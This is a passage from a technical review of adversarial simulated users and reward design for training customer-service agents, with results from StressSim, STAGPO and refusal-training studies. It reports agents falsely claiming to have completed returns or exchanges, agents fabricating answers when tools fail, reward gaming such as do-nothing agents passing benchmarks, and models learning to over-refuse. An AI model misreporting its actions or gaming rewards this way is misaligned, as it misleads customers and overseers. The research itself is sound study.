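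| E, wants a forbidden exchange | 0 | 0 |

The score handles D better than a target band does. D agrees to whichever colour the agent proposes, so a lucky guess passes the coverage test. If the guess is wrong, the failed conversation is invalid because D never stated the true colour. The score therefore penalizes the adversary heavily for using D.

E gets the highest possible score because E can give every detail politely and consistently. The tests check only the user's conduct, not whether the shop's rules allow the request. The search can't invent E, but it would exploit any request like E's that is already among the tasks, so the developer still has to verify the goals in advance.

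B's score depends on why the learner fails, because the coverage rule can invalidate a conversation in which the learner never asks for the order number. The adversary therefore does better by volunteering the number late than by waiting to be asked. This fits the search results on τ-bench, where the most common tactic, delaying a detail until a certain stage, appeared in 34 per cent of the final planner instructions.

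The search runs separately for each task and agent:

1. A language model writes several variations on a starting set of planner instructions.
2. Each variation controls the user in one conversation with the agent and receives a score.
3. The search selects the best variations that produced valid conversations. A language model rewrites them, using the scores, the sub-goals the agent failed and any validity tests the user failed.
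4. Each new variation gets one conversation, and the search keeps the highest scorers among the old and new variations.

The search uses four rounds and 20 conversations per task, or 1,000 conversations for 50 tasks. Because each variation gets only one conversation, luck affects the selection. An agent that fails 40% of ordinary conversations will sometimes fail with an easy user, and that user may then score as well as a difficult one. A longer search might find harder users, though the evidence is mixed. With one agent, pass^4 fell from 0.168 to 0.100 when Sharma and colleagues raised the budget from 10 to 20 conversations. At 40 conversations pass^4 was no lower, but pass@4 fell from 0.668 to 0.568.

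### Results beside the hand-written users

Sharma and colleagues used 50 tasks each from τ-bench's shop, τ-bench's airline and MultiWOZ, a benchmark of travel and restaurant bookings. They collected five valid conversations per task, discarding the invalid ones and retrying up to 15 times. The success rates therefore cover only conversations that the judge accepted. For comparison, they ran versions of the four behaviours from Shim and colleagues. The results for the agent built on gemini-3.8-flash in the shop were:

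| Simulated user | One attempt succeeds | pass^4 | Valid at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.8% | 0.320 | 96% |
| Emotional | 60.8% | 0.392 | 92% |
| Fragmented messages | 57.2% | 0.144 | 92% |
| Tangents | 62.0% | 0.296 | 66% |
| Unavailable service | 54.4% | 0.200 | 80% |
| StressSim | 38.4% | 0.100 | 100% |

When the search targeted gpt-5.6-sol, that agent's pass^4 in the shop fell from 0.296 to 0.112. The share of conversations valid at the first attempt rose from 96 to 100 per cent.

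StressSim lowered the single-attempt rate much more than any of the hand-written users did. The difference in pass^4 between StressSim and the fragmented messages is less certain, since 0.044 on 50 tasks is about two tasks.

On MultiWOZ, the unavailable-service customer was harder than StressSim for all three agents tested. For gemini-3.8-flash, pass^4 was 0.916 with the standard user, 0.620 with StressSim and 0.160 with unavailable services. Sharma and colleagues write that the unavailable-service customer was clearly worse at preserving the goal, citing first-attempt validity of 80 and 84 per cent, but those figures come from the other two agents. With gemini-3.8-flash, validity was 98 per cent, so invalid conversations are a poor explanation for its low score.

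Across the nine combinations of benchmark and agent, first-attempt validity averaged about 95 per cent for StressSim, 93 per cent for the standard user and 75 to 87 per cent for the hand-written users. The comparison favours StressSim because its search had already filtered out planner instructions that led to invalid conversations, whereas the hand-written users had no such filtering.

The drop in pass^4 doesn't mean that most of the requests became impossible. The published averages imply that gemini-3.8-flash failed all five conversations on 9 or 10 of the shop tasks with the standard user and on 14 to 16 with StressSim. For kimi-k2.6, the number rose from 5–8 to 18–20. Any impossible request like C's would have to be among these tasks. The agent succeeded at least once on each of the others, which rules out an impossible request but not a guessing game like D's.

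### How often the judge is wrong

If the judge wrongly accepts a conversation, the agent may be blamed for the user's behaviour. To check the judge, two people applied the same tests to 100 conversations, about half of which the judge had accepted. Sharma and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

On information coverage, the judge's kappa was 0.343 with the first annotator and 0.736 with the second. The annotators didn't agree closely with each other either, with a kappa of 0.525. According to the published error rates, the judge flagged 13 conversations for missing information, and the first annotator agreed on only 3 of these and the second on 8. Neither annotator found missing information in any conversation the judge had passed.

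The judge was therefore too strict on coverage. This is the safer error here, but it may have led the judge to discard some real failures in which the agent never asked for a fact. That would make the agents look slightly better than they were.

On overall validity, the kappas were 0.679 and 0.840. By the same calculation, the judge accepted 51 conversations, of which the first annotator rejected 5 and the second 3. If a tenth of the accepted conversations with gemini-3.8-flash in the shop were invalid, and the agent failed in all of them, removing them would raise its success rate against StressSim from 38 to 43 per cent. That is still far below the 59 per cent with the standard user, so errors at this rate can't explain the drop.

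However, the rate could be higher among failed conversations, where it matters most. The search favours conversations that the agent fails and the judge accepts, so it also favours any unfair behaviour that the judge misses. An audit for this problem would sample only failed conversations with the final adversarial users.

### Could another agent satisfy these users?

Sharma and colleagues did not check solvability separately, but one of their experiments partly serves as a check. They tested gpt-5.6-sol with the planner instructions that had lowered gemini-3.8-flash's pass^4 to 0.100. The pass^4 of gpt-5.6-sol was 0.304, about the same as its 0.296 with the standard user. If those instructions had made most of the requests impossible, gpt-5.6-sol should have failed too.

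This evidence is about the users as a group. The averages imply that gpt-5.6-sol satisfied 35 or 36 of the 50 users at least once, but only 16 to 24 in four or more of five conversations. A reference-agent filter requiring four successes out of five would therefore certify fewer than half of the users. Many of the users it rejects may be fair, since gpt-5.6-sol also fails often with standard users.

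No results from other agents are available for the users optimised against gpt-5.6-sol. A developer could have several strong agents attempt each of these users' requests five times. This would take 250 conversations per agent, a quarter of the number the search uses.

Another gap in the coverage test is that it requires the user to state every fact but not to state it in time. This gap is hard to close by reading transcripts. In 8% of the planner instructions for τ-bench, the requests were ordered so that an early action can block a later one. In the headphone shop, for example, the agent can exchange items only once per order. If a customer confirms the exchange of the headphones and then mentions a charging case from the same order, the agent can no longer exchange the case, even though the customer has stated every fact.

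This request is solvable if the customer would have mentioned the case when asked about other items. To find out, a developer could restart the conversation from just before the exchange and have the agent ask.

Three published transcripts, presented as representative failures, show how hard it can be to assign blame:

- **The kettle.** A customer asks kimi-k2.6 to return a kettle and a keyboard. The agent reports that it has submitted the return, but it never called the return tool. The customer had given all the necessary details, so the agent is clearly at fault.
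- **The train.** After booking a restaurant for Sunday, a customer asks gpt-5.4-nano about a time after 16:45 on Monday without mentioning a train. The agent moves the restaurant booking to Monday. It should have asked what the customer meant, but the customer also reads the changed booking and doesn't object, as most diners would.
- **The chair.** A customer wants to exchange a broken chair for "the same item". The agent explains that the shop requires a different version, and the customer picks a black one. The agent reports that exchange, but its tool call names the original chair as the replacement.

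In the third case, the agent's report was false. But the customer's wording suggests that the hidden goal was an identical chair. If so, the user abandoned that goal, which also conflicted with the rule the agent described, and the failure involved both goal drift and a request like E's.

### Changing users while an agent trains

StressSim tests agents without training them. *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the simulated user while the learner trains. A coding agent supervises the training by reading conversations and logs, and it can adjust the simulated user, the intermediate rewards and the training settings without restarting. The coding agent is meant to improve the learner, so it is not an adversary, but a badly chosen change can still make a task impossible.

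Part of the simulated user is a set of explicit rules with adjustable settings, such as how many facts it gives per reply and how often it volunteers one. The program checks each change against an allowed range. It also blocks changes that raise the difficulty while the learner's recent success rate is below 80 per cent, and it rejected four early changes to the turn limit for this reason.

A success rate of 80 per cent shows that most tasks were solvable under the old settings, but not whether they are solvable under the new ones. A shorter turn limit could make it impossible to serve a slow customer. When the supervisor later cut the limit from 10 turns to 6 in a programming benchmark, the learner's score fell by 0.246, and the supervisor reversed the change.

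In the same benchmark, a faulty counter caused a more serious problem. One setting specified how many questions the learner had to ask, but the counter ignored turns in which the learner both asked a question and gave an answer. As a result, 41 per cent of the conversations deadlocked. The range check could not detect this because the error was in the code and the setting was within its range. According to the log, the code was repaired after the supervisor diagnosed the deadlock from the conversations.

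Tasks can also become too easy. Increasing the number of facts per reply from one to three made the simulated user disclose the reference solution. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't guarantee a change has the intended effect.

A four-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 60.0 per cent of the programming tasks. The best earlier method reached 43.9 per cent, and the same learning algorithm without the supervisor reached 20.0 per cent. The gain on τ²-bench was smaller, from 18.5 to 21.5 per cent. Because the supervisor could also change the rewards and training settings, we can't tell from these results how much the changes to the simulated user helped.

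*SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. It leaves the tasks, tools, rewards and validator unchanged and doesn't adapt a simulated user. During training, it adds reminders about the tools' required arguments and advice on recovering from errors, and gives more weight to conversations whose failures are easier to diagnose and correct. It removes the added text before testing. On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, accuracy was 40.25 per cent, compared with 30.75 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning, with one training run for each.

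In this design, a solvable task stays solvable because the program only adds text to what the learner sees. A policy that solved the original task can ignore the additions and solve it again. Hu and colleagues prove a version of this for policies with no restrictions on what they can represent.

The same argument can apply to a simulated customer. If the customer adds a story about a holiday but still gives the same facts at the same times, a solvable request stays solvable, provided the story takes no extra turns and needs no reply. The argument does not cover a customer who withholds the order number or makes the requests in a different sequence. Developers could therefore allow such chatter freely and reserve resource-intensive checks for changes in what the customer discloses and when.

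### Solvable users who don't resemble customers

A simulated user can pass all these checks and still behave unlike anyone the agent will serve. In the chair transcript, the customer announces "chef's knife ready" before choosing a replacement. The kettle customer hears that the return label will arrive by email, then sends four more messages about how to get it. Both requests might be solvable, but the failures are weak evidence of how often the agent would fail with real people.

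Hand-written instructions can cause this problem too. Phan and colleagues cite evidence that language models exaggerate such instructions to a degree that varies by model. To counter this, they reward their simulator for showing a behaviour at a suitable point, naturally and consistently with the task, and penalise it for describing the behaviour instead. They also let the customer withhold only information the customer has. Across nine unfamiliar users, all simulated, agents trained with their simulator averaged 29.54, compared with 26.10 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user.

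*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) makes resemblance to people the aim of the search. A program writes several personas for each task and adds each one to the simulator's usual instructions, leaving the goal and validator unchanged. An evolutionary search then improves the program $G$ according to

$$\mathcal{M}(G) = \lambda_h\,\overline{P}(\text{human}) + \lambda_b\,\overline{B}_{\text{cover}}, \qquad \lambda_h + \lambda_b = 1$$

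The first term comes from a classifier trained to distinguish human users from the standard simulator. It uses 19 features, such as message length, how early the user gives identifying details and how often the user objects. The second term measures how well the personas cover the range of human behaviour in the reference conversations. It also discourages personas that the classifier labels as human but that behave unlike any real customer. The score does not depend on whether the agent fails.

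In a blind comparison, annotators judged the resulting users to be human 80.4 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as the standard simulators. Training on conversations with these personas also raised task success with live people by 23 per cent over the default baselines. This is more direct evidence of practical value than a low pass^4 against an optimised user. But the search doesn't test solvability, and realism doesn't guarantee it, since some real customers refuse to identify their order.

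A developer who wants difficult but plausible customers could generate personas this way and let the adversary choose only among those that a reference agent can satisfy. No published experiment appears to have tested this combination.

Odd simulated users can still expose real faults. An agent that claims to have submitted a return without calling the tool might do the same with an ordinary customer. Because StressSim separates the planner from the speaker, a developer can test this by keeping the planner's instructions and replacing the speaker with one that uses plain, typical wording. If the agent still fails, the odd phrasing wasn't the cause.

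## What impossible requests do to training, and what is lost by removing them

No agent can reliably serve customers C, D and E within the rules. In the training data, C mostly wastes computation, while D and E can teach the learner bad habits. A developer who removes all three avoids these problems, but the learner then never practises turning anyone down.

### Groups in which every conversation fails

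With C, who never identifies the order, all eight conversations in a GRPO group earn 0. Each reward then equals the group's average, so every advantage is 0 and the learner learns nothing from the group. Only a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model still affects training. Bao and colleagues used 64 conversations per training step on τ²-bench, eight for each of eight tasks. If 30 per cent of customers were like C, about 19 of those conversations would contribute nothing, and getting 64 useful ones would require running 43 per cent more conversations.

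The share of wasted computation can be even larger, because an agent may keep asking C for an order number until it reaches the limit. If conversations with C take 30 actions and the others take 12, C accounts for just over half of all actions.

Solvable requests waste conversations too. The learner satisfies A 90 per cent of the time, so all eight conversations succeed in 43 per cent of A's groups, and those groups provide no signal. But A's groups lose their signal because the learner has nearly mastered A's requests, whereas C's groups provide none at any point in training.

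Extra penalties can replace this missing signal with noise. Suppose the developer deducts 0.05 for each failed tool call and lets the reward fall below zero. If only one of C's eight conversations contains a failed call, its advantage is about −2.6. A conversation that fails while the other seven succeed gets the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. Training would therefore push the learner hard to attempt fewer lookups, even though no lookup could have helped this customer.

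### Rewards for guesses and broken rules

E does more harm than C if the validator requires the forbidden exchange. While the learner keeps the rules, E's groups provide no more training signal than C's. But if it breaks the rule in one conversation in a group of eight, that conversation gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the seven correct refusals get −0.4 each. A learner that breaks the rule in only 2 per cent of conversations will do so at least once in 15 per cent of groups, and training on each of those groups makes the violation more likely.

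Customer D has a secret colour. Guessing it earns 0.5 on average, while asking until the turns run out or passing D to a human earns 0. So training favours guessing over admitting that a fact is missing. Once the learner always guesses, further updates cancel out on average, but the habit stays and may carry over to customers who would have answered a question.

Bao and colleagues measured a related effect on solvable tasks. The reward on τ²-bench's retail tasks doesn't depend on whether the customer agreed to the change. When the customer's "yes" got lost, the untrained four-billion-parameter agent asked again 74 per cent of the time and went ahead with the change in 18 per cent of cases. After training with clear users, it went ahead in 78 per cent.

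### Training with users who get cut off

It might still be worth training with difficult users, provided that their requests are solvable. Bao and colleagues tested this by replacing sentences in the customer's replies with the word "inaudible". They never masked the opening message, and fixed the masked positions in advance for each task, so all the conversations in a group lost sentences in the same places. They compared five ways of training:

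- with no masking
- with each sentence masked with a probability of 0.2
- with a probability of 0.4
- with a mixture that rotates between 0, 0.2 and 0.4
- with a curriculum that rises from 0 to 0.4 over eight passes through the tasks

They then tested each agent with clear and masked users. The success rates for the four-billion-parameter model, on τ²-bench's retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a benchmark of travel and restaurant bookings, were:

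| User during training | τ²-bench, clear user | τ²-bench, masked at 0.4 | ToolWOZ, clear user | ToolWOZ, masked at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Clear | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Masked at 0.2 | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Masked at 0.4 | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| Mixture | 51.0% | 43.1% | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Curriculum | 52.9% | 42.2% | 86.5% | 75.4% |

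Models trained with masked users did no better with masked users at test time than models trained with clear ones. Training with the mixture scored two or three points higher than training with clear users, but this is within the noise, since three training runs of a single configuration on ToolWOZ differed by as much as 6.1 points. On τ²-bench, training with the two fixed masks did worse than training with clear users in 22 of 24 comparisons across checkpoints and test conditions, by 7.2 points on average. One result from a two-billion-parameter model favoured masked training, by 38.9 to 33.3 per cent when tested with masked users on τ²-bench, but that difference was also within the noise.

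These users were hard to serve but seldom impossible. When a sentence containing an order number, email address or similar detail was lost during training at 0.4, the agent asked about it in 76 per cent of cases. The missing detail was recovered in 94 per cent of cases, mostly because the customer repeated it. Only 2.8 per cent of conversations had a detail that was never recovered, and those scored 28.9 points lower. The study therefore provides little evidence about the effect of customers like C, but it does show that a harder user isn't necessarily better for training, even when the request is fair.

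The result may not hold for an adversarial user. Sentences were masked at random, and the agent could tell from the word "inaudible" that something was missing. But B leaves out the order number without comment, which tests whether the agent notices that it is missing.

### Credit for single turns

Part of the difficulty may lie in GRPO itself, which gives every turn of a conversation the same advantage. If an agent asks a good question and then wrecks the booking, training discourages both. Bao and colleagues therefore propose STAGPO (state-grouped policy optimization), which works as follows:

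1. Before each action, the agent writes a note, hidden from the user, about what the task needs, what is missing and what the last tool calls returned.
2. The program finds turns in different conversations whose notes describe the same situation, for example a restaurant booking with the area and party size known and the day missing.
3. It compares how those conversations ended, counting later successes for slightly less, and adds the difference to each turn's ordinary advantage.

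In their worked example, three conversations reach the same situation. In two of them, the agent asks for the missing day and eventually books. In the third, the agent tries to book without it and fails, and that turn gets an advantage of −2.09 instead of −1.

STAGPO normally follows a *cold start*, a short round of supervised training on 33 of the model's own successful conversations. The two-billion-parameter model's results, when both training and testing used masking at 0.4, show how much the cold start matters:

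| Method | ToolWOZ | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.0% | 24.0% |
| GRPO after the cold start | 62.5% | 39.6% |
| STAGPO | 67.1% | 35.4% |
| STAGPO after the cold start | 76.8% | 40.6% |

On ToolWOZ, STAGPO beats plain GRPO only with the cold start. Its lead there comes from comparing turns, because an agent that wrote the notes but trained with ordinary GRPO scored only 60.1 per cent. On τ²-bench, STAGPO leads plain GRPO by 16.6 points, but by only 1.0 when both have the cold start.

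STAGPO gets no training signal from C either. With a pass/fail reward, every turn of every conversation leads to a reward of 0, so comparing turns gives zero, just as comparing conversations does.

### Agents that stop declining

Real customers make impossible requests, and an agent that has only seen requests it could fulfil has had no reason to learn to say no. Removing impossible requests from training therefore has a drawback, although the case for it seems strong so far.

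The clearest measurements come from mathematics. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't rely on group averages. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30 per cent of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 per cent afterwards.

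They then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, most of which lacked a necessary fact or contained a contradiction. For these, the reward was 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for anything else. The effects on refusals and on GSM8K, a set of answerable school problems, were:

| Model | Unanswerable problems refused, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | GSM8K correct, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
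|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% |

The smallest model did not learn to refuse until 30 per cent of its training problems were unanswerable. In the other models, larger shares reduced accuracy on answerable problems more. When half the problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 95 per cent of the unanswerable ones, but its average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55 to 45 per cent.

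A language model wrote the new training problems, and two of the researchers judged about 87 per cent of a sample to be correct. Some of the faulty problems still had an answer, and on those the reward taught the models to refuse wrongly.

Shi and colleagues also found that training only on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions from 9 to 99 per cent. However, all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored even higher.

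Tool-using agents show the same weakness. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke a tool that the agent needed and left no alternative. The untrained model recognised that the task was impossible 12.2 per cent of the time. After supervised training on successful runs, the rate fell to between 0 and 0.3 per cent. Agents trained with GRPO often wrote that the tool seemed unavailable, then made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards designed as if every problem had a solution.

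They corrected the supervised version by altering 30 per cent of the training examples, some of which now ended in a fatal error and an explicit refusal. The refusal rate rose to between 97.8 and 99.6 per cent. Adding only the refusal examples gave a rate of 99.2 per cent, and accuracy on three kinds of altered but solvable task didn't fall sharply, so the model hadn't learned to refuse everything. They didn't test the correction with reinforcement learning.

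Rewards are probably not the whole explanation. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) describes tests in which a search tool returned an explicit refusal. Search-R1, an agent that was never rewarded for answering "unknown", abstained less than 1 per cent of the time. But two general-purpose models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, abstained only 3.2 per cent of the time, while three others averaged 83.7 per cent.

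A model that learns one kind of refusal doesn't necessarily learn the others. *TIAR* (2026), which trains models to abstain with a modified version of GRPO, reports that the models abstained on more than 95 per cent of questions whose answer nobody knows, but on only about 46 per cent of questions with a false premise. A request from a customer who wrongly believes the shop allows an exchange seems closer to a question with a false premise.

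None of this justifies leaving C and E unchanged in the training data. Shi and colleagues restored refusals by rewarding them, but a validator that still requires an exchange would give no reward for a polite refusal.

### One request, two delivery dates

The developer can instead treat declining an impossible request as the correct outcome and pair each such request with one that the agent should fulfil. Suppose the headphone shop accepts exchanges only within 30 days of delivery. Two versions of E send the same first message and give the same details when asked, but one received the headphones 12 days ago and the other 45 days ago. The agent can find the delivery date in the order record.

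For the 12-day order, the validator requires the exchange. For the 45-day order, it requires an unchanged order, a recorded refusal with the right reason, and a message telling the customer. With equal numbers of the two versions, simple habits score as follows:

| Agent's habit | 12 days | 45 days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always exchanges | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always declines, citing the 30-day limit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
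| Ends the conversation at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks the date | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third row is 0 because of the recorded refusal. Without it, an agent that did nothing would score 1 on the 45-day order. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that, for this reason, a do-nothing agent passes 38 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6 per cent of its shop tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar check in which an empty conversation passes 5 of the 115 shop tasks.

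A list of prohibitions isn't enough either. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a business software benchmark, has 165 tasks that combine forbidden actions with required results. Agents avoided the forbidden actions in 91.2 per cent of attempts, and most failures came from leaving out something required.

The equal split matters because if only a tenth of the orders were too old, an agent that always made the exchange would score 0.9 and might look well trained.

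Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show what happens without the pairs. They gave language models short Python programs, half of them correct and half with one deliberate bug. The model could call a program correct, or call it buggy and supply an input that exposed the bug. In one run they trained a model only on the buggy programs. Within 30 steps, the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80 per cent to zero.

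Pairs don't help if the reward for one answer is far too high. When the average reward for finding a bug was three times that for calling the program correct, the two models ended up recognising only 45 and 52 per cent of the correct programs. When it was twice as high, they recognised 79 and 78 per cent. This happens because an update that makes "buggy" more likely on one program also makes it more likely on the others, until the model has learned to tell buggy programs from correct ones.

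Paying for refusals without checking them is riskier still. Bottman and Oblomkov also analyse a common scheme in which a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake costs $\lambda$. An agent that answers correctly with probability $p$ earns more by refusing when

$$\lambda > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The learner satisfies B 30 per cent of the time, so any penalty above 0.43 would teach it to turn B away instead of asking for the order number. With the paired requests, a refusal on the 12-day order earns 0, the same as a failed exchange, so trying is always worthwhile.

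*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) takes a softer approach to training customer-support agents. It multiplies the reward for a good answer by $0.4 + 0.6g$, where $g$ is a judge's score for following the rulebook, including its rules on ineligible customers. The judge doesn't score refusals above helpful answers that follow the rules. But if $g$ can fall to 0, an answer that breaks the rules still keeps 40 per cent of its reward, which is too much for a forbidden exchange.

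### Getting the first refusals

Even a perfectly paired training set can fail to teach refusal. GRPO forms a separate group for each request, so a learner that always makes the exchange scores 0 in all eight conversations about the 45-day order. The group is as silent as C's. If the learner declines with probability $q$, a group of eight contains both outcomes with probability

$$1 - q^8 - (1-q)^8$$

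Lv and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 12.2 per cent before training, at which 65 per cent of groups would have a signal. After supervised training on successes, the rate was 0.3 per cent, and only 2 per cent of groups would have one. It therefore seems wise to include refusals in the first round of training, or to show the learner some examples before reinforcement learning begins.

An adversarial user would make the shortage of refusals more harmful. Suppose the reference agent has learned to decline and handles the 45-day order correctly 95 per cent of the time, while the learner never does. The regret is 0.95, compared with 0.50 for B, so the generator would produce almost only old orders, and the learner would gain nothing from them. If the learner began to decline, it would see too few recent orders to learn when not to. The developer can prevent both problems by having the program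 draw the delivery date at random after the adversary has chosen the customer's behaviour.

### Which requests to repair and which to remove

Pairing C with B can repair it in the same way. Both begin with the same request and no order number, so the agent can distinguish them only by asking. For C, the validator would require the agent to ask for the email address, the name and postcode, and the order number, then transfer the customer to a human. An agent would fail B if it transferred everyone and C if it never gave up. Without such pairs, rewarding transfers teaches the agent to give up, which is why Shim and colleagues removed the transfer tasks from their test.

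The developer has to change D's behaviour or remove D, because changing which outcome counts as correct can't fix the problem. An agent that proposes a colour and gets D's agreement has followed the policy and can't know that anything is wrong. Rewarding a transfer instead would penalise the agent for believing the customer.

Test sets already include several of these outcomes. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) has 132 customer-service cases with hand-written correct decisions:

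- In 71, the agent must approve or refuse by rule.
- In 34, it must pass the case to someone else.
- In 12, the customer misremembers a fact and the record contradicts it.
- In 10, the agent must verify the customer's identity before acting.
- In 5, the right action depends on whether the customer keeps pushing.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes how to create impossible versions of a task automatically. A program collects successful runs of the task, finds the tools that all of them used, and removes those tools. The modified task may still be solvable by a route that none of the runs took. If the program removed the exchange tool, for example, an agent might still be able to return the headphones and place a new order.

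No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on paired customer requests. The evidence that training on pairs would work comes from work on mathematics, programs and broken tools.

### Hard requests that the filter removes

A filter removes fair requests that are too hard for the reference agent. If that agent has never learned to decline, the filter also removes requests that should be refused. The agent fails every 45-day order, so the filter treats those orders as impossible, and the learner doesn't learn to decline them either.

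Two studies give a rough idea of how many tasks a filter could remove. In Nguyen's coding test, the filter would have discarded 83 of 128 tasks with known solutions. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 639 tasks proposed for a benchmark of computer terminal work, of which 125 had no honest success. Those tasks may be very hard, or they may have unclear instructions or a faulty validator, so fewer than 125 may be hard but fair.

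Nobody appears to have measured what an agent loses by training without such requests. For GRPO, the immediate loss should be small, since a request that the learner never satisfies gives no signal. The loss comes later, as the agent improves. A request with a success rate of 2 per cent produces a useful group of eight attempts, one with both successes and failures, only 15 per cent of the time. If practice on other requests raises the success rate to 20 per cent, that figure rises to 83 per cent, but the agent can't learn from the request if the filter has already removed it.

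A developer can reduce this loss by setting rejected requests aside and retrying a few of them whenever the learner improves. Each retry of a customer like C wastes another eight conversations, so it helps to start with requests that have a saved solution and a customer who will disclose every fact the solution requires.
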